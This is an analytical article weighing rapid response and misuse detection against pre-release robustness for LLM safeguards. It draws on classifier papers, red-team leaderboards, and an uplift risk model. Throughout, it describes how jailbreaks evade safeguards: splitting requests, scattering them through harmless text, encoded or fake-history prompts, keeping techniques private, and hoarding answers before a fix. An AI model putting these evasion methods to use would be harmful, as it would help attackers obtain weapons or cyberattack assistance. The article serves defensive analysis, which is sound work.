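# Can rapid response and misuse detection replace proven robustness before an AI model is released?

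## How misuse safeguards work before and after release

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of text, that answers written requests. The most capable models can explain things that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, so their developers add safeguards, which are measures to keep users from getting harmful help. Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and outside the model they filter traffic or set rules about who may hold an account. They guard most heavily against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

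No developer has shown that its safeguards resist all jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. For instance, a user who is refused may still get the answer by splitting the request into steps that each look innocent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in its notice *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model.

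A developer can hold back a dangerous model until testing shows that its safeguards withstand serious attack, or it can release the model, expecting someone to break the safeguards, and repair them quickly each time. Whether fast detection and repair can replace robustness proven before release depends on how much harm can occur before a repair, what share of misuse the developer detects, and whether a repair stops more than the one attack that prompted it.

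### One request through a hosted model

Suppose a user asks a chat product for help making a chemical weapon. The product runs on a hosted model, which the provider keeps on its own computers and the user reaches over the internet. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) gave an imaginary developer safeguards that they expected real companies to use. The table sorts those safeguards, plus a later review of logs, by when each one acts.

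| Safeguard | When it acts | Effect on the answer to this request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | When the user opens an account | None directly; a banned user finds it harder to return |
| Input classifier | Before the model starts to answer | Blocks in real time |
| Refusal training | As the model answers | Blocks in real time |
| Output classifier | As the model answers | Blocks in real time, sometimes midway |
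| Review of logs | After the answer has gone out | None |
| Account suspension | After repeated suspicious requests | None; stops the user's next requests |
| Bug bounty | When an outsider reports a jailbreak | None |
| Classifier update | After the developer learns of a jailbreak | None; blocks later requests of the same kind |

The developer completes refusal training before release. It trains the model on examples of requests to decline, then rewards refusals that people or other AI systems judge to be good. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, such training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A reworded request can therefore still succeed.

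A classifier is a second AI model, usually a smaller one, that scores text for harmfulness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two of them at Anthropic. They listed permitted and forbidden topics, used a language model to generate example conversations for each, and added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques to vary them. The input classifier scores the user's request. The output classifier estimates, at every token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that estimate passes a set threshold. The user keeps any text already shown, and in one trial a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. In an automated test using jailbreaks held out of the training data, the model refused more than 95% of attempts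 with the classifiers and 14% without them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps in that design. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless material, so that the input classifier saw only fragments. An attacker could also get the model to answer in substitute words that make sense only alongside the question. The paper's remedy, the exchange classifier, scores each stretch of the answer together with the request. Red teamers, people whom a developer pays to attack its own system, found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, though two finds are too few for a reliable ratio and the two systems guarded different Claude models. Later versions run a simple check on all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to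 a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, whereas the 2025 design had added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. Interrupting fewer users also improves security, because the developer can lower the threshold for flagging and catch more attacks before honest users start to complain.

If a request gets past all of these safeguards, the user has the answer, and the remaining safeguards can only limit what happens next. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it describes its CBRN protections, separating measures that make the system harder to jailbreak from those that detect jailbreaks when they occur.

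Misuse detection starts with logs of past traffic. Offline classifiers can be more powerful than real-time ones because no user is waiting for them to finish, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which was written for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain CBRN weapons. Reviewing past traffic can also reveal patterns that no single exchange shows, such as a harmful project split into harmless-looking questions. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better than software does, but the Frontier Model Forum describes their work as slow and hard to scale.

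A provider's response to a detected user varies. The imaginary developer described by Clymer and colleagues first suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans the account, and it reports the worst cases to the authorities. The developer checks identity at the start because a ban does little if the user can immediately open a new account. In its outside review of OpenAI's safety framework, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, lists account-level enforcement, refusal training and real-time classifiers among the protections of GPT-5. Providers can also use evidence from past conversations to change the real-time layers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained its flagship model GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk.

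Developers also use identity to decide what a user is permitted to do. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that advanced cybersecurity work with Astra would at first be open only to a group of testers. Anthropic exempts some customers from its real-time classifiers after manually checking their organisation and security practices. These exemptions serve legitimate research, but they also make trusted customers' login credentials a target for attackers.

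Developers learn of other jailbreaks from outsiders. In a bug bounty programme, the company pays people who report a weakness; in 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak. It also hired firms to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Once the developer has an example, it can automatically generate variations, add them to the training data and deploy a retrained classifier. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that does this every 24 hours. The argument that rapid response can replace proven robustness depends on this cycle of reporting and retraining.

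### What a broken safeguard is worth to an attacker

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. For example, a user might put a fixed passage of text around almost any question about chemical weapons and get a detailed answer. Universal jailbreaks are much rarer than jailbreaks that work on a single request. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early chemical-weapons classifier, 339 people got past the defences on the first of eight questions. Four of them got past the defences on all eight, which took each of them an estimated 33 hours or more.

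Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Sharma and colleagues require it to produce detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, a procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as if it had no safeguards. In practice, testers count an answer as harmful when it contains at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. A statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know which definition its author used, how long people tried and how skilled they were.

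The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half and trained a classifier on machine-made variations of the earlier ones; the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. A rate that low still offers limited comfort against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

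1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.0053, this comes to about 41% for 100 attempts and 93% for 500. Real attempts are not independent, because a blocked technique tends to stay blocked and a patient attacker learns from failure, so these figures only illustrate how fast small rates add up. The multi-turn tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) account for repeated attempts by passing the model on a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Those tests covered the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product.

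An attack may get past a model's safeguards without making harm much more likely. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm that comes from having the model. For example, someone who would succeed once in a hundred tries without the model and three times in a hundred with it gains an uplift of two percentage points. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that it gave the same exploit task to a range of weaker models and all of them succeeded. By that account, the jailbreak provided almost no uplift, though the account comes from the company whose safeguards had failed.

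Jailbreaks can also make the answers they extract less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. Under two jailbreaks that disguised the request and the reply, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two results suggests that attackers can look for jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

To claim that a model is safe enough to release, developers have to combine such measurements. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold in a stated setting. For example, a developer might argue that misuse of its hosted chat product by lone amateurs adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm per year, and support each step with red-team results and expert estimates. Clymer and colleagues wrote a complete example for an imaginary company.

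### Novices and well-resourced attackers

Safeguards that stop one kind of attacker may hardly slow another. Clymer and colleagues build their whole argument around novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make progress towards a CBRN weapon. Sharma and colleagues point out that the answers must also be reliable, because a non-expert cannot tell a correct instruction from a wrong one. Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works on only one question in ten would leave a novice stuck at the next step.

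Novices are also the attackers that rapid response is best suited to stop. Someone who can't devise a universal jailbreak has to find one that others have published or put up for sale, and the developer's staff can search for it in the same places. If the attacker's project takes months, the developer has time to block the jailbreak before the attacker finishes.

A well-resourced attacker has money, technical staff or expert knowledge, and may need only a handful of answers to fill gaps in a plan. Such an attacker can build a jailbreak and keep it off the forums. Tests by Cunningham and colleagues show how much skill matters. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries against their first two-stage system and found no jailbreak that got answers to all the target questions in nearly full detail. Expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial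 effort and automated tools. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker where small amounts of guidance are enough, and it regards those threats as less likely than the ones it designed for. Tests of the classifiers cannot settle whether that judgement is right, because it depends on who the attackers are.

### Hosted models and open weights

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so when the provider replaces a classifier there, the new one applies to every user's next request. The new classifier can restrict more requests or fewer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. The provider can also withdraw the model. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister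 model Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

A fix may not reach every user at once. Large developers also sell their models through other companies' cloud services, where the safeguards may differ, and requests from customers with exemptions do not go through the same classifiers. A developer that has fixed its own chat product still has to check the other ways to access the model.

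A developer that releases a model with open weights has no such control. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machine. Input and output classifiers are separate programs, so the user can leave them switched off. Copies keep the effects of refusal training, but further training can undo them, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The developer receives no logs and has no accounts to suspend, and old copies keep working even if it publishes a corrected version.

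Companies that build products on open weights can add their own misuse detection, but it covers only the traffic through those products, not private copies of the model. Most of the developer's remaining options, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, must be used before publication. Filtering also has limits, because a user can restore the missing knowledge through the prompt or further training. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, and Anthropic lists it among the ways an attacker could obtain a private model without its safeguards. Rapid response is therefore an option only while the provider alone holds the weights.

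## The argument that fast repair can stand in for proven robustness

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a system that resists them all. It proposed this because attackers had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of their release, and a decade of research on the similar problem of attacks that fool image-recognition systems had brought little progress.

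### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that rapid response can substitute for robustness could mean at least three things. Suppose a developer releases a model only after expert testers have attacked it for 100 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The *replacement* claim is that a developer with a good response team can release the model without any such test. The *lower-bar* claim is that the developer must still test the model, but 20 hours is enough because it can repair what the testers miss. The *upkeep* claim is that the 100-hour rule still applies, and the response team must keep the model equally hard to break as attackers learn.

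Peng and colleagues call rapid response an "alternative paradigm", but their position is nearer to the lower-bar claim than to the replacement claim. They give up only on perfect robustness. They warn that response alone may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can directly cause substantial harm, and the systems in their experiments had a classifier screening requests from the start.

The large developers take a similar view. Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, including some harmful ones, and wanted to find and fix the major ones before malicious users could exploit them. It still doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models launched in July, describes safeguards that the company judged sufficient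 before release. OpenAI planned to keep running automated attacks on its own system after release, and to reproduce, mitigate and retest each reported jailbreak. Outsiders cannot tell from the "sufficient" judgment how much the prospect of later repairs lowered OpenAI's standard for release.

Clymer and colleagues make the upkeep claim using a hypothetical developer that may not release a model whose estimated risk is above a threshold. After release, the developer's testers keep searching for weaknesses. If they find that risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a one-month grace period to correct the deployment, by restricting access if necessary.

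However, this scheme fixes only the level of risk, and the robustness needed to meet the threshold can vary. The testers attack a system that learns from their successes, updating after every three harmful requests they get answered or every 24 hours. The time they need under those conditions goes into the risk estimate. A developer that patches faster could therefore meet the same threshold with classifiers that are easier to break. An upkeep claim about risk can thus contain a lower-bar claim about robustness, but one for which somebody has measured how much the patching helps.

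### The argument in five premises

The general argument for releasing a model on the strength of rapid response runs as follows.

1. No developer can show before release that its safeguards resist every jailbreak.
2. After release, the developer notices successful misuse.
3. The developer has a fix in force before the misuse leads to serious harm.
4. The fix also blocks variants of the attack that the developer has not seen.
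5. The process keeps working against people who know how it works.

Therefore, the developer may release the model without having proven its safeguards robust.

Premise 1 only explains why anyone would want a substitute. The conclusion that the substitute would keep the public safe depends on all four of the other premises. Suppose a man has a universal jailbreak for questions about chemical weapons. If the developer never notices him, his jailbreak can keep working even while the developer retrains its classifiers every day on other people's jailbreaks. If the developer notices him within the hour but he needed only one answer, he already has it before the new classifier is in place. If the fix recognises only his exact wording, he can reword the prompt. And if he knows that the developer searches public forums for jailbreaks, he can keep his technique secret until he needs it.

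Small failure rates on each premise may also add up to a large gap. If premises 2 to 5 each held for 90% of attacks, independently of one another, all four would hold for only about 66% (0.9⁴), and about a third of attacks would get through. Real failures probably cluster, because an expert who can avoid detection is also likely to need fewer answers and to be better at inventing variants. Clustering would bring the total below a third but concentrate the failures among the most capable attackers.

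Peng and colleagues name most of these premises as conditions for their own proposal. They see an advantage if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before anyone uses it for a dangerous request, because the developer then has a chance to see the technique early. On premise 5, they warn that attackers who learn how a particular response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

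Their experiments address only premise 4. A classifier retrained on one example of each attack strategy blocked most new attacks of the same kind, but the researchers assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. They supplied the examples themselves and did not measure how long a company would take to obtain them.

Whether premise 3 holds depends heavily on the type of harm. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer of its biology safeguards, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with several steps. Clymer and colleagues concede that if an attacker could cause harm in much less time than days or weeks, a developer probably could not update its safeguards in time. They leave such threats as an open problem.

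A developer can make premises 2 and 3 easier to satisfy by blocking more than it needs to, although honest users then get more refusals. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it calls these requests a safety margin. A weak jailbreak may get an attacker answers to requests in this margin but not to dangerous ones. If the developer sees that happen, it can start the repair before anyone has obtained serious help.

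### How robust safeguards are at launch

Anthropic says full robustness is probably impossible, but it also wants to sell imperfectly protected models. Independent testers have reached a similar result. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that attacks new models in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

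The same tests show that robustness can improve quickly. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known way to get one model to answer questions about biological misuse. With another model, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new technique. But biology is among the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute often found it much easier to break the same models on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into defence.

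*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, compared flagship models from four developers under nearly identical conditions. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. One technique might embed the request in an unfinished technical manual and ask the model to fill in the gap. Others might encode the request or invent an earlier conversation in which the model had complied. The researchers combined these techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer.

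Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack succeeded on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones there. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72, and they called it universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of that set. They tested the table's models in June and July 2026. The cost column gives their estimate of what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The lower bound for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

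| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. When 1,000 random draws produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. This estimate assumes that the draws represent the whole space fairly and that the scoring missed nothing, but a manual check of 600 answers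 found that the automatic scoring had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues also left out the strongest type of attack, dynamic attacks, because of the cost. They used only static attacks, which send prepared messages whatever the model replies. Dynamic attacks adjust to the model's replies, and the researchers acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

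Other tests of the same models did find universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's comparison found none in GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, but the UK AI Security Institute had developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final fix. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks before release, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The zeros in FAR.AI's comparison may therefore partly reflect successful repair, but they also come from an easier test.

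Fable 5 similarly shows that a model can pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still give many harmful answers under sustained pressure. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), automated attack software obtained 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,315 from its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The study counted an answer only if at least four of five AI judges, from different companies, agreed that it was harmful. Most of the harmful answers came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. These totals do not contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks, because the study counted single answers and its requests covered ten categories of harm.

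This evidence supports premise 1 as worded. Testers have broken even well-defended systems, and a test that finds nothing cannot rule out an attack that nobody tried. But the same evidence counts against the replacement claim, because it shows that a developer can demonstrate a *level* of robustness before release. The hours of expert work and the dollars spent searching for an attack are imperfect measures, but they distinguish a model that breaks for $58 from one that withstands the same attacks. According to Timm and colleagues, the weaker developers could close much of the gap with publicly described defences that their competitors already run. Developers cannot justify leaving out those defences on the grounds that perfect robustness is impossible.

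Repair has also helped make the best models more robust at launch. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, beginning with the layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in mid-2025. Developers can protect a new model with classifiers trained on attacks against older ones. This history supports the lower-bar and upkeep claims, but a developer releasing its first dangerous model has no such repairs to draw on.

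### Impossible proof as a reason to withhold release

Someone who accepts premise 1 could draw the opposite conclusion. If nobody can show that the safeguards will hold, and the model could help someone cause mass casualties, then the developer should not release it. On this view the developer has the burden of proof, and a promise of quick repair is no reason to release the model until there is evidence for premises 2 to 5.

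Clymer and colleagues accept part of this view. Their risk threshold applies before release, but they do not require proof that a model can resist every jailbreak. Requiring that proof would rule out releasing any model that is dangerous without its safeguards, because no system has met that standard.

Such a rule would have drawbacks. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so the company argues that wide access gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in that argument, also says this chance may shrink as models get better at attacking.

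Withholding one model also achieves less if an attacker can use another. Timm and colleagues point out that someone whom one model refuses can look for a weaker one. The UK AI Security Institute expects any given capability to become cheaper to build over time, which makes it harder to ensure that every model with that capability has safeguards. It argues that strong safeguards on leading models can still delay the moment when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. But withholding a model delays access even more, so this argument supports withholding as much as it supports release with imperfect safeguards. Withholding could achieve a great deal if the model is far ahead of all others, but it achieves little if a competitor offers the same dangerous help behind weak safeguards.

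A developer can also withhold some of a model's capabilities. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. Governments can force a developer to suspend access, as happened with both models after one reported bypass.

Supporters of release and supporters of withholding can agree that perfect safeguards are unachievable, so they disagree mainly about premise 3. If an attacker needs months of help, demanding perfect robustness means giving up the model's benefits for protection that repair might also provide. The argument for withholding the capability is much stronger when a single answer is all the attacker needs.

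### The comparison with software patching

Software companies release operating systems and web browsers knowing that people will find security flaws in them. They ask researchers to report the flaws, and the companies then rank the flaws by severity and send out fixes. Nobody expects the companies to prove beforehand that there are no flaws. The argument is that if this is acceptable for software, it should be acceptable for AI models.

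Much of the way software security is organised carries over to AI models. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which security researchers submit flaws to companies, and announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Timm and colleagues followed the custom of private disclosure by sending AI companies the full report before publishing a version without the operational details. Central updates work even better for a hosted model than for most software, because users do not have to install anything.

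AI developers have not yet agreed on a scale for how severe a jailbreak is. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A technique posted on a public forum that gives expert-level help with many attacks on the first try would score high on all four, while the score would be low if a specialist needed many attempts to extract something a weaker model would also provide.

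Such a scale can help a developer decide what to fix first. A jailbreak that requires specialist knowledge scores low on the fourth criterion, how easily people can obtain it. That is sensible when the concern is novices, but it can understate the risk from a well-resourced attacker, who may already have the knowledge.

Repairing a jailbreak is different from repairing a software flaw. A programmer can often trace a flaw to particular lines of code, correct them and run the attack again to confirm that it fails. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned in training, so there is no single faulty line to correct. The developer instead trains a classifier on examples and measures how often it catches the attack. After Amazon's researchers reported their bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the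 remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Repairing dozens of jailbreaks this way could make a product safer but much less useful to honest users.

A fix can also miss the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks in their collection because they expected providers to have patched the widely shared versions, while the mechanism behind each one could still work in a new form. Progress in one domain may not extend to others. The expert-chosen attacks included ten that were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that a public jailbreak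 written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Software patching also relies on users wanting the fix. The owner of a vulnerable computer usually does, and can search the machine for intruders and remove them. In AI misuse, the user is the attacker, and the people at risk may never have used the model. The provider can refuse the attacker's next question but can't take back an answer the attacker has already copied. The closest parallel in software is a data breach, where a patch fixes the vulnerability but doesn't recover the stolen files.

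## The exposure window: how much harm fits in before a fix

The exposure window is the time from the first successful use of a jailbreak until a fix is in place and somebody has checked that it works. The more an attacker can obtain and do in that time, the less harm the fix prevents. Premise 3, that the fix arrives before the misuse leads to serious harm, holds only if the attacker needs longer than the window to cause that harm.

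### The stages of the window

Suppose a user finds a jailbreak that gets detailed answers about chemical weapons from a hosted model. The exposure window then consists of the stages in the table.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls the timing |
|---|---|---|
| First successful use | The user obtains a harmful answer | The attacker |
| Detection | A classifier, an employee or an outside researcher notices the jailbreak | Partly the developer |
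| Confirmation | Staff reproduce the jailbreak and judge how much help it gives | The developer |
| Interim restriction | The developer suspends accounts, blocks more requests or withdraws the product | The developer |
| Fix | The developer retrains a classifier and deploys it | The developer |
| Check of the fix | Testers repeat the attack, with variations, on every route to the model | Mostly the developer |

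Developers can prepare for every step from confirmation onwards by writing procedures, keeping staff on call and automating the retraining. Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills before release, so that a developer can be confident it will respond within the planned time.

Detection is harder to plan for, because the people who know about the jailbreak may not want the developer to find out. It may take only hours if an attacker posts the technique on a public forum, but an attacker who keeps it private can delay detection as long as his traffic doesn't look suspicious.

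An interim restriction limits the damage while engineers work on the fix, but honest users get extra refusals or lose the service. The final check matters because a fix may miss reworded attacks or not yet cover every route to the model.

Even the start of the window can be hard to date. An attacker may split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, so no single answer marks the first success. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) introduced two sets of difficult biosecurity and cybersecurity questions to measure how much this splitting and ordinary jailbreaks help attackers, and how easily defenders can detect them. Both kinds of attack got useful help and easily evaded existing detectors. A developer that finds such a pattern in old logs may learn that the window opened months ago.

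### What a four-day window allows

In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs 100 answers to carry out his plan and can use ten a day. If the developer takes three days to detect his jailbreak and one more to confirm it, fix it and check the fix, the exposure window is four days and he gets 40 answers. He would need a ten-day window to get all 100. In general, he gets *q* × *W* answers, up to the total he needs, where *q* is the number he can use per day and *W* is the length of the window in days.

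He gets ten fewer answers for each day the developer saves. If the developer suspends his account as soon as it notices him, without waiting for the fix, and he can't open another, he gets only 30.

He keeps the answers he has, though. If he finds another jailbreak and the developer again takes four days to fix it, he reaches 80 answers, and he completes the set halfway through a third window. If each new jailbreak takes him a month to find, his ten days of questions stretch to about 70 days. The fixes slow him down, but he can still finish if he is willing to keep trying for that long.

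### How the uplift model turns delay into risk

Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to convert this kind of delay into an estimate of risk. The model is a set of formulas that calculates the additional damage per year expected from novices if a developer releases an AI assistant.

The calculation starts with the *time-cost curve*, which gives the probability that a novice succeeds after working on the project for time *t*. Experts estimate one curve, *p*₀(*t*), for a world without the assistant. They use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate another, *p*₁(*t*), for a world in which anyone can use it without safeguards.

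*Willingness to pay* describes how long novices will keep going. The payment is in time, not money, and *f*(*t*) is its probability density. Experts also estimate *a*, the number of attempts to expect per year, and *D*, the damage to expect from a successful one. Without the assistant, the expected damage per year is

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where the integral runs over all times from zero upwards. It averages the chance of success over attackers who give up early and attackers who persist.

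The developer estimates the *cost of evading safeguards* from red-team tests. Each tester tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many have been answered after how much time. A partly helpful answer earns a partial score. Banning testers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to replace the account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. From these records, the developer extrapolates *E*(*r*), the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

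Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per day when there are no safeguards. Then *r* requests take him *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them. At the end he has the same answers either way, so the researchers give him the same chance of success:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

Here *p*₂ is the time-cost curve for the assistant with safeguards. The equation shifts each point on the unguarded curve to a later time.

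In an invented example, a novice makes three requests a day, and evading the safeguards takes him an extra 16 hours per request. Sixty requests would take 20 days without safeguards. The safeguards add 40 days, so after 60 days he is only as likely to succeed as he would have been after 20 without them. Suppose also that there are 20 attempts a year, and that half of the novices give up after 60 days and half after 180.

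| Situation | Chance of success after 60 days | Chance of success after 180 days | Average | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant (*p*₀) | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Assistant without safeguards (*p*₁) | 6% | 14% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards (*p*₂) | 2% | 6% | 4% | 0.8 |

The 6% for an unguarded assistant after 60 days reappears in the bottom row after 180 days, because the safeguards make everything take three times as long. Multiplying the last column by *D* gives the expected damage. The uplift is

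*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀,

where *R*₂ is the same integral as *R*₀ with *p*₂ in place of *p*₀. In the example, releasing the assistant with safeguards adds 0.4 successful attacks per year, and releasing it without them adds 1.6.

The printed formula for *R*₀ mistakenly uses *p*₁ where the paper's definitions require *p*₀, the chance of success without an assistant. As printed, it would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one and give 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2 attacks per year, which would mean that releasing a dangerous assistant prevents attacks.

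### When a universal jailbreak suddenly appears

These formulas apply to safeguards whose strength stays constant. To find out how long a developer has to respond once safeguards fail, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which novices begin their projects at random times and a universal jailbreak completely disables the safeguards on a chosen day. They then recorded how the rate of successful attacks changed.

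Risk rises to its new level gradually after that day, because the attackers still have work to do. In the example above, a novice who is 60 days into his project has a 2% chance of success, the same as someone who has spent 20 days with an unguarded assistant. If the jailbreak appears at that point, his chance of success follows the unguarded curve from day 20 onward. It reaches 6% after another 40 days, instead of the 120 more it would have taken with the safeguards intact.

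In the paper's simulation, risk passed the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The researchers conclude that a one-month grace period is short enough, since the developer can restrict access if it finds no better remedy.

The three months follow from example parameters, and the researchers call the choice of one month arbitrary. They also describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Risk would cross the threshold sooner if projects were shorter or the threshold were closer to the normal level of risk. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute presents the method as one possible path and expects some developers to need stricter thresholds.

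The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the grace period begins only when the developer notices that risk is rising. A developer that uses the full month of its grace period therefore has at most two months to notice. If noticing takes ten weeks, the correction comes too late even though the developer has kept to its grace period.

### Answers saved for later

The attacker who needs 100 answers can use only ten a day, but with a universal jailbreak he can ask all 100 questions in one afternoon, save the replies and work through them over the next ten days. By the time the developer notices him on the third day, he already has every answer, so suspending his account or withdrawing the AI model would come too late. Shortening the four-day window to one day would not have helped either.

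Clymer and colleagues leave this strategy out of their calculation. They assume that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains little from more. In their example, experts judge that he can't benefit from more than three a day because he has to spend the rest of his time on other parts of the project. On that assumption, a developer that patches every 24 hours leaves him with only a few useful answers. But he could collect more answers in a day than he can use that day.

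Hoarding conflicts with the simulation's assumptions for the same reason. The researchers assume that an attacker's progress at any moment depends only on his current chance of success and the assistant the developer is then offering, so a repair slows him down at once. An attacker who had saved many answers would continue at the unguarded pace.

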